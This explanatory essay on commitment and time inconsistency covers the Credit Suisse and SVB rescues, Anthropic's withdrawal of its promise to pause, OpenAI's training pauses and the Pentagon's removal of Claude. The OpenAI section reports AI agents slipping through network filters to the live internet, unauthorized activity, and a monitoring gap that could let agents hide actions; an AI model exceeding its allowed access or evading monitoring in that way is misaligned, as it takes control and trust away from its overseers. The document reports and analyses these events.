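An expert group that advised the Swiss government interviewed foreign officials and private institutions, most of whom considered a global financial crisis much less likely than the finance ministry and central bank did. But the group's report, published by the Federal Department of Finance, left open whether the prepared plan could have worked.

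### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $209 billion in assets and served mainly technology companies and the funds that invest in them. Like Bank of the Commonwealth half a century earlier, it had bought bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9 and were about to withdraw another $100 billion on the morning of Friday, March 10. California's regulator closed the bank that day.

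At first the FDIC refused to protect deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit. It announced that uninsured depositors would receive part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest. This was much like the modified payoffs it had tried in 1983 and 1984.

The refusal lasted two days. Other banks came under strain over the weekend, and on Sunday New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had $110 billion in assets. Federal officials then used the systemic-risk exception, the escape clause in the 1991 law, to let the FDIC protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature in full. The Federal Reserve also offered other banks loans of up to a year against the face value of their high-quality bonds, so a bank could borrow $100 against a bond that would have sold for $85.

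Shareholders of SVB and Signature lost their investments, bondholders took losses, and the directors and most senior executives had to leave. The FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured deposits had cost $15.8 billion, including $14.2 billion for SVB. Other banks, including those that had avoided SVB's mistakes, had to cover this cost instead of taxpayers.

Regulators had done little to prepare for SVB's failure. The bank filed its first resolution plan in December 2022, and the FDIC was still reviewing it in March. American rules required only the largest banks to issue loss-absorbing bonds, so SVB did not have to. Enough of these bonds would have made uninsured depositors safer and given them less reason to run.

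According to the FSB, officials used the exception less because of the two banks' size than because other banks had similar businesses and relied on similar deposits. Farhi and Tirole model this danger, which special rules for the very largest banks do not prevent.

Uninsured depositors at SVB clearly did not count on a rescue, or they would not have run. But depositors elsewhere then saw the government rescue them. When First Republic, another regional bank, failed on May 1, the FDIC did not use the exception, but large depositors again escaped losses. JPMorgan Chase, already the country's largest bank, bought First Republic and took on all its deposits, at an estimated cost to the FDIC of $13 billion.

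The Bank of England made a firmer threat against SVB's small British subsidiary. It announced on Friday that it would put the bank into insolvency unless important new information emerged. The announcement attracted potential buyers, and by Monday HSBC had bought the bank for £1. The threat was believable because British finance could do without the subsidiary's services. Even so, officials worried about the technology firms that banked there and spent the weekend looking for alternatives to insolvency.

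### Did the promise fail again?

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, complained that the Swiss had not followed the "playbook" and had left markets unsure whether governments would use resolution (China Daily, 2023). Governments had promised for more than a decade that creditors would pay when a big bank failed, but holders of Credit Suisse's bail-in bonds lost nothing in the first major test of that promise.

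The FSB rejects the conclusion that resolution does not work. FINMA had a plan ready and has said it would have used it that Sunday if the merger talks had failed. Shareholders and AT1 bondholders lost heavily. The Swiss state lost no money, because Credit Suisse repaid the guaranteed loans by the end of May and UBS gave up the guarantee against losses in August.

This reply shows that officials could have kept the promise. But time inconsistency is about whether they still want to when the time comes, and the Swiss authorities preferred a different plan. The shareholders' losses are also weaker evidence of progress than they seem, because Continental's shareholders lost heavily after its rescue in 1984. The reforms were supposed to make large creditors lose money too, and most of Credit Suisse's creditors did not.

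Preparing the bail-in may still have helped the Swiss government bargain with UBS. The government had until Monday morning to find a solution. If its only alternative had been a disorderly bankruptcy, UBS could have demanded more public money, much like Romer and Rosenthal's school official. We do not know how much the plan changed the terms.

Some evidence also suggests that investors had believed the threat. In July 2023, representatives of 13 large investors told the FSB that the market had expected Credit Suisse's bondholders to take losses in a resolution. They may have remembered their expectations selectively, but prices before the takeover support part of their account. On the Friday before the deal, AT1 bonds with a face value of about CHF 16 billion were worth about CHF 5 billion. Berndt and colleagues' data end in 2022, so their study cannot show whether the rescue made lenders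 less worried.

The 2023 solution would be difficult to repeat. The expert group pointed out that no Swiss bank could take over UBS if UBS failed. The government would have to find a foreign buyer, nationalize the bank, or carry out the kind of bail-in it avoided in 2023, this time on a larger bank.

### The canceled bonds in court

The AT1 bond contracts contained a commitment device, a clause stating when holders would lose their money. FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write the bonds off, saying that public support had triggered this clause. On the same day, the government amended an emergency ordinance to authorize the order, according to the law firm Borel Barbey (2025).

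On October 1, 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order because it lacked a legal basis, according to the court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025). The judges found that the event the contracts required for a write-off had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still had enough capital. They also found the amendment to the ordinance unconstitutional, according to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025).

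The ruling did not return any money to the bondholders. It concerned one test case among complaints from about 3,000 investors, and the court had not yet decided whether to reverse the write-off (Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025)). FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and the lower court suspended the remaining cases until the appeal is over (Federal Administrative Court's *Suspension of AT1 cases* (2025)).

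Other rulings in 2026 favored the Swiss government. A court in New York rejected an appeal by Credit Suisse bondholders who had sued Switzerland, *CS-Übernahme* (Frank, 2026) reported in July. The Swiss Supreme Court upheld the use of emergency powers in a case about the state's liability (Feller and Frey, 2026, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*). In October it ruled that the finance ministry had lawfully cut or canceled bonuses for the bank's top three levels of management (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026). The AT1 appeal was still pending on October 22, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

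The case shows how hard it is to specify in advance when investors must bear a loss. A clause that depends on a bank's capital may not apply when the bank is failing because its customers have lost confidence. If the Supreme Court sides with the bondholders, regulators may hesitate to cancel such bonds in another weekend rescue. But if regulators can add the necessary powers on the day they use them, investors cannot know beforehand which losses they have agreed to bear.

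### How much capital UBS needs

The Swiss government, the Federal Council, has since tried to make a future refusal less damaging. According to the Federal Council (2025), Swiss parent banks have to back only part of the value of their shares in foreign subsidiaries with capital. The government's main proposal is to raise this to the full value over seven years.

Suppose a parent bank values a foreign subsidiary at $20 billion and has backed 60% of that, or $12 billion, with its own capital. In a crisis, the subsidiary's value falls to $5 billion. The $15 billion loss uses up the $12 billion and another $3 billion of capital that was supporting the rest of the bank. With 90% backing, the bank would have set aside $18 billion, enough to cover the loss. With full backing, it could lose the whole subsidiary without weakening its other businesses.

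Selling foreign subsidiaries is one way for a failing bank to save itself or shrink. According to the government's reasoning in FX News Group's *Swiss Federal Council draws lessons from Credit Suisse crisis*, Credit Suisse's options were limited because losses on its subsidiaries reduced the parent bank's capital. Fully backing subsidiaries with capital would let a bank sell one at a poor price and survive. Like the limits that Chari and Kehoe would set beforehand, this would reduce the damage from a failure.

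The government sent a bill for full backing to Parliament in April 2026 (Federal Council, *Too-big-to-fail regulations*, 2026). UBS, the only bank affected, opposed it. A committee of the Council of States, the upper house, then proposed allowing AT1 bonds to make up half of the backing. The business lobby economiesuisse welcomed this change in *Banking Regulation* (2026). The change would have made UBS's safety depend more on a type of bond whose cancellation was still in dispute after the Credit Suisse ruling.

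On September 23, the full Council of States voted 29 to 16 for a stricter version that requires 90% backing with CET1 capital, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). In November, a committee of the National Council, the lower house, also supported 90%, but by only 13 votes to 12 over a proposal for 80%. La Télé's *Lex UBS* (2026) reported that the full house would debate the bill in December. UBS estimates that the 90% rule would require about $16 billion of extra capital, according to Colliander's *Bakslag för UBS* (2026).

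Another government proposal, described in the Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026), would require banks to prepare for a run by getting assets ready as collateral for central bank loans. SVB had not done this properly, and in 2022 it did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve.

FINMA's *Recovery and resolution* describes a resolution of UBS as feasible and says the regulator plans to add other options, including a sale of the whole group. But in April 2026 FINMA warned that UBS's emergency plan, though it met the formal requirements, still needed practical work before it could protect financial stability (CeFPro Connect's *UBS crisis plan under fire from Swiss regulator* (2026)). Formal compliance offers little reassurance, since Credit Suisse received full marks in 2022 and collapsed the next year.

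### Safeguards in calm years

Capital rules cost banks money every year, while the benefit appears only in a crisis. If each dollar of equity cost UBS 5 cents a year more than a dollar of debt, its extra $16 billion would cost $800 million a year. If the rule reduced the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, it would save the country an average of $1 billion a year and be worth having. But even without the rule, 98 years in 100 would pass without a disaster, and in those years UBS could point to a cost with no visible benefit.

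The United States loosened its rules during such a period. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter federal supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, and the Federal Reserve then relaxed many requirements for banks in between. SVB grew rapidly within that range. A Federal Reserve review in April 2023 concluded that the looser rules and a less assertive style of supervision had hindered oversight of the bank. The old rules might not have saved it, however, because its managers had also neglected obvious risks.

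After SVB failed, American regulators proposed requiring large banks to hold more capital and many regional banks to issue loss-absorbing bonds. Banks campaigned hard against the capital proposal, and regulators had adopted neither proposal by the end of 2025. That November, they instead relaxed a limit on how much the largest banks could borrow relative to their capital.

The FDIC also simplified its resolution planning in April 2025. It no longer expected large banks to write a failure scenario or explain how a temporary successor bank would operate, and asked them to focus on information that would help it sell a failed bank quickly. There is some justification for this, since the FDIC had struggled to gather such information in 2023. But a plan for a quick sale is less useful when the only possible buyers are already very large, or when many banks fail together.

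Safeguards can hold up even as memories of a crisis fade. Swiss lawmakers were still tightening the rules more than three years after Credit Suisse failed, and the upper house rejected its own committee's softer version. They had a special reason to remember the danger, because UBS had become the country's only globally important bank. Even so, the requirement had fallen from 100% to 90% before becoming law, and one more vote in November would have produced a tie on 80%. If Parliament keeps the seven-year transition and it begins in 2028, UBS will not have to meet the full requirement until 2035, twelve years after the rescue.

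## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In it, Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. Anthropic was both the proposer, because it wanted to build the next model, and the reviewer that had promised to refuse. In the banking cases these roles were separate, since a bank asked for help and officials decided whether to give it.

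No AI company had published such a policy before, and 11 others later adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy institute. Many of these policies also included conditions for halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause.

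### How the promise worked

Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. The company defined capability levels, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, and matched them with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model was going to reach a level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment until they were.

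Anthropic defined ASL-3 in detail. It covers misuse of a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic built automated filters to check what users ask and what the model answers. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost.

Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the 2026 revision at Anthropic, thought these levels would require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. He saw no way to do that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach these levels within two years.

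The promise gave Anthropic a reason to prepare early. Suppose safeguards take 30 months to build and a model will need them in 12. If work starts now, the pause lasts 18 months, and each month of delay adds a month to the pause. But if the company cannot build the safeguards alone, the pause has no end, however early work starts.

Anthropic wanted the promise to put this kind of pressure on its own staff, so the promise partly resembles the commitment contracts people use to guard against their own later weakness. The company also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that governments would turn parts of it into law.

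### The escape clause

A footnote in the policy allowed for exceptions. Williams and Freund report that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Their example is "a clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help prevent it.

Anthropic widened the clause in the second version, which took effect in October 2024. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

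Anthropic could not easily trigger this exception itself, although releasing better models may have encouraged its rivals to hurry. The exception was still quite likely to arise. Suppose each of five rivals had an independent 30% chance of nearing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The promise would bind Anthropic only if none of them did, and the chance of that is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle. Yet Anthropic had called the policy "a public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. Many people thought this was binding, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct them.

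### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic released version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. The new version separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if safeguards were not ready, unless the escape clause applied | No commitment to pause |
| ASL-3 protections | Anthropic had to maintain them | Anthropic must still maintain them, whatever rivals do |
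| Protection against theft by hostile states | A requirement for more capable models | A recommendation for the industry |
| AI that can do AI research | Two thresholds; at the lower one, Anthropic had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable | One threshold, based on the higher of the two; a similar explanation is a recommendation for the industry |
| Plans for new safeguards | Broad standards for future levels | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap with specific but nonbinding goals |
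| Reports on risk | Reports on individual models | Risk Reports every three to six months on all public models and some internal ones |

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. It also kept an anonymous channel for staff to report violations and a yearly outside check on whether it had followed its main procedures. It added a promise to try to match a rival's safeguards if they worked better and cost about the same.

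However, Anthropic had previously promised strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals did not keep up. It now promises weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. If it releases a model partly because rivals already pose similar risks, the Risk Report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

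Anthropic (2026) lists three further revisions in its changelog. In version 3.1, in April, the company clarified the threshold for AI research and noted that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and refined the rules for updating risk assessments between regular reports.

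None of these versions restored the promise to pause. Anthropic's freedom to pause adds nothing to a commitment, since it could always have paused without a policy. The trust's new powers matter more because they give someone outside management a say in who checks its reasoning.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause would do little good if its rivals carried on. Less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to study the most advanced models.

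Suppose two developers each have a new model that lacks the safeguards it needs. Releasing both would do $20 billion of expected harm to the world. Releasing only one would still do $15 billion of harm, because many attackers could use either model. Pausing costs a developer $8 billion.

| $ billion | Expected harm | Cost of pausing | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 20 | 0 | 20 |
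| One pauses | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Both pause | 0 | 16 | 16 |

A developer that wants the smallest total loss will pause if it trusts the other developer to pause too, but not alone. A developer that cares only about its own profit will continue either way. Karnofsky thought some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

This argument depends on how much of the harm a rival would cause anyway. If a single released model did $10 billion of harm instead of $15 billion, the total loss when one developer paused would be $18 billion, and pausing alone would be worthwhile. Anthropic has an interest in believing that a rival would cause most of the harm anyway.

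The company also argued that it could not provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

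Test results had been less clear than Anthropic expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not prove that a model could help an amateur make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

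Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. It now doubted that unclear results would persuade anyone, especially when American politics favored economic growth and competition over AI safety.

### A costly trigger

Karnofsky gave another reason, which applies to any rule that the reviewer itself has to trigger. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause and badly damaged the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models fell short of the threshold or that the safeguards would be good enough, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments.

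Suppose a developer would lose 50 by treating a dangerous model as safe, and would lose 40 by declaring a model dangerous, because the declaration would require a pause. If the tests leave the developer unsure, it will declare the model dangerous only when it thinks the chance of danger is above 80%, because 0.8 × 50 = 40. If a declaration requires only extra filters and a report, and the developer loses 5 by making it, the developer will declare the model dangerous when it thinks the chance is above 10%.

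Anthropic's record fits this pattern fairly well. It activated ASL-3 without being sure that its models needed it, when the safeguards were manageable. On February 10, 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling out the threshold was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold.

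Reducing the consequences of declaring a high risk should make a developer more candid, but it also makes the declaration less of a safeguard. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can report that a risk is high and still release the model. Another remedy would be to keep the pause and have someone outside the company judge the tests. That would reduce the incentive to interpret them favorably, but it would not resolve unclear results.

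Karnofsky thought the old policy had worked best when its goals were ambitious but achievable. The goal of stopping people from getting around the filters had made busy teams across the company cooperate. Staff had felt much less urgency about ASL-4, because they could either gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make gradual improvements and hope the full safeguards would not be needed soon. He expected public goals, embarrassment at missing them and poor performance reviews to create much of the same pressure. The Roadmap is too new to show whether he is right.

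### Was it ever a commitment?

Critics objected that Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the promise. One recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Others said that people had chosen careers partly because of the promise. Karnofsky admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, or of people making plans because of those promises.

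Karnofsky also pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. The critics saw that freedom as the problem, since a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can delete the commitment first. Schelling's house buyer stood to lose $5,000 to a third party, but Anthropic had no such payment to make, so it lost only trust by giving up its promise.

Some critics rejected the distinction between careful and careless developers, questioning whether a careful company is still careful if it moves as fast as a careless one to keep up. They also noted that the people deciding whether to pause stood to gain financially if the company did not. These objections are good reasons not to let Anthropic be the only judge of its argument about rivals, though they do not refute it.

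Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, and publishing a worrying report while releasing the model will not have the same effect. They fear that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything comparable to the Roadmap or the Risk Reports.

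But they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. If the company had left the promise in place and used the escape clause later, it would have had a reason to argue that its model added little risk, even if that was false. They also value the information about internal models, though Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. They think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if that is the only solution to the problem.

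Williams and Freund were less alarmed than others partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If informed outsiders did not believe the promise, withdrawing it cannot have removed much pressure on rivals or governments. The promise had more effect inside the company, as the work on filters shows.

### How far this was time inconsistency

The case partly resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, because several benefits of Anthropic's promise came early. Staff built better filters, other companies adopted similar policies, and California, New York and the European Union drew on such policies when they wrote their own rules. A pause in 2026 would have cost Anthropic a great deal and could not have increased those benefits.

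Time inconsistency does not require anyone to learn anything new, but Anthropic says it learned a good deal. One way to tell whether time inconsistency or learning explains the change is to ask whether the company would still have made the promise in 2023 if it had known what it knew in 2026. It would be time inconsistency if the company would have made the promise for the early benefits and then broken it, whereas if it would have promised something else, the first policy was a mistake. Karnofsky says the revision corrected design flaws, and that he would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy if he had foreseen how hard it would be to change.

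The unclear tests support this explanation, since Anthropic seems to have expected clearer thresholds. Competition supports it less well, because the escape clause shows that Anthropic had already thought about reckless rivals in 2023, and by October 2024 it had prepared for more ordinary ones. Anthropic knew that it might not want to pause when the time came, but it kept calling the policy a commitment.

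Anthropic changed the policy before it had declared any model over a threshold that required a pause. Karnofsky preferred this to a last-minute change, which might soon have been needed and would have suggested to other companies that they could drop a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient. Revising the policy early was more honest than reversing it suddenly, but it also meant that nobody saw whether Anthropic would keep its promise.

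Unlike in the banking cases, most of the harm from refusing would also have come from rivals catching up. Depositors and businesses needed Continental Illinois to stay open, but the public did not yet depend on Anthropic's next model, and customers could have kept using the current one during a pause. The case is therefore weak evidence about a reviewer deciding on a plan that the public needs. An agreement among developers could also have reduced the harm from pausing, whereas an agreement among banks would not have protected Continental's depositors.

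### OpenAI stops training

Karnofsky did not expect a policy like Anthropic's to make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own. Within six months, OpenAI had interrupted some of its most important work.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a similar if-then rule. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. For cyberattacks, this level means the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was developing. The company slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

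OpenAI therefore acted before it was certain that Astra had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's version 3.0 had meanwhile dropped its references to cyber operations.

OpenAI also had other reasons to stop. In July its models had been involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI startup. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs where they could execute code or reach the internet, and restarted each job once it had better protection. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

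A second pause followed an incident on September 20. An AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had assumed this could not happen. The company stopped that training run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and after further testing by people or systems trying to break through.

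During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own systems and resumed training on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

These were real refusals, though OpenAI was still judging itself. Under its framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, with oversight by a board committee. Earlier in 2026, METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organizations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but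 Reuters reported that they had not verified this.

The framework required OpenAI to have safeguards for Astra, but the September pause was a response to an accident and did not follow from a promise made in advance. OpenAI might have chosen differently if the accident had happened at a less convenient time.

### Why OpenAI could afford to pause

The first pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI resumed training eleven days after the September incident. If its nearest rival was 90 days behind, the two pauses together would have used up 25 days, or about 28%, of that lead. A two-year pause like the one Karnofsky feared would have been about eight times as long as the lead.

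OpenAI could also end the September pause through its own work, since engineers can close a gap in a network filter and test the repair in days. Anthropic could not have set a date for making its model weights safe from the best state attackers, because RAND thought nobody yet knew how to do this.

OpenAI's public business continued during the pause, including its annual developer conference in San Francisco on September 29. The company had stopped work on models that most customers were not yet using, so the public had little reason to demand that it resume. A pause that withdrew a widely used model would be a harder test.

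Continuing to train its latest models had also become riskier for OpenAI. By October, it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Another serious incident could have led to lawsuits or new laws. But the government did not force OpenAI to stop, and President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

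OpenAI reported that the new security rules caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Unlike a two-week pause, this burden lasts as long as the monitoring does. OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems appear.

OpenAI has since tried to make stopping part of its normal procedure. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. If OpenAI follows such a rule strictly, work will stop when the evidence is missing, instead of continuing until somebody proves it is dangerous.

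In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also stop the output of models in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. These controls make a pause technically easier, but OpenAI would still lose time to its rivals if it paused.

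OpenAI now makes much the same argument about rivals as Anthropic. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that its pause hurt it competitively and that a company holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI wants developers to agree on thresholds and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. If rivals kept to such an agreement, each would lose less by pausing. But OpenAI has not yet proposed an exact threshold for the first check, on how well people can monitor a model, or explained how a developer would pass it. Without a clear test, developers would again have a reason to interpret uncertain results in their own favor.

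## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

The Pentagon gave up Claude when its staff already relied on it, whereas OpenAI paused work on models that most of its customers were not yet using. On February 27, 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. The Pentagon finished in early October.

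The Pentagon was the reviewer because it could accept or refuse Anthropic's terms for Claude. The fallback outcome, if it refused, was working without Claude.

### Two limits on use

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

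In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not restrict lawful uses of a critical tool or insert itself into the chain of command (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

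On February 24, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it from sensitive contracts. He also raised the possibility of declaring Claude essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

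Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". But a customer with good alternatives has little need to compel a supplier, so the second threat, to compel Anthropic, may have made the first less believable. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth carried out the first threat. He also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and called the decision final. On March 5 the Pentagon told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 1.

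### How much the military relied on Claude

Claude was long the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Staff used it mainly to turn large amounts of raw information into readable intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said it was closer to a chatbot than an independent agent and had no connection to weapons.

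Claude was also part of Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that helps analyze intelligence and select targets. Reuters reporters, writing in Air Force Times in March, found that Maven contained many instructions and automated tasks built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Palantir would have to replace the model and also rebuild parts of its software.

People who knew these systems disagreed about how long a replacement would take, partly because they were describing different tasks. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. But the military also had to check the new model's security and reconnect the software around it. One contractor told Reuters that recertification could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, thought it could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an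 existing one.

Some organizations had less to lose. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models.

The phase-out made refusal much cheaper. Suppose going without Claude costs the military $100 million a month, a replacement takes seven months, and switching costs $200 million. An immediate ban would cost $900 million, while a phase-out that let the military use Claude until the replacement was ready would cost only the $200 million. A Pentagon that valued freedom from Anthropic's limits at $500 million would therefore refuse only if it could phase Claude out.

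A phase-out works only if the old supplier's product stays available. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already offered to assist with a transition. The Pentagon also had some protection if relations worsened, because Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. A supplier that ran the model on its own computers could have made the six-month phase-out far more difficult.

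### Waiting for a settlement

Six months also gave staff time to hope they would never have to carry out the order. A technologist at the Pentagon told Reuters that some people there were "slow-rolling" the change. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to switch suppliers quickly or make it easy to switch back.

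It was reasonable to expect a settlement. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

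Suppose a team needs 100 hours to move its work to another model now, or 150 hours if it waits and has to rush. A settlement would make the move unnecessary. If the team thinks a settlement has probability s, the expected work from waiting is 150(1 − s) hours, which is less than 100 when s is above 1/3. Now suppose missing the deadline would also hurt people's careers, and they would work another 150 hours to avoid this. Waiting is then better only when s is above 2/3.

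Each team that waits to replace Claude leaves more work dependent on it at the deadline, which makes the deadline harder to enforce, much as each new house on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain made it harder for the government to refuse flood protection. Pressure from above seems to have limited the waiting. One official told Reuters that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

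### How the removal went

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. But in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to take over Claude's classified work, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Claude was still in use when the deadline passed. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). That was 214 days after the March instruction, about a month longer than the 180 days allowed.

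It still took much less than 12 months. Saunders may have had harder cases in mind, or officials may have approved the replacements unusually fast because their leaders wanted them.

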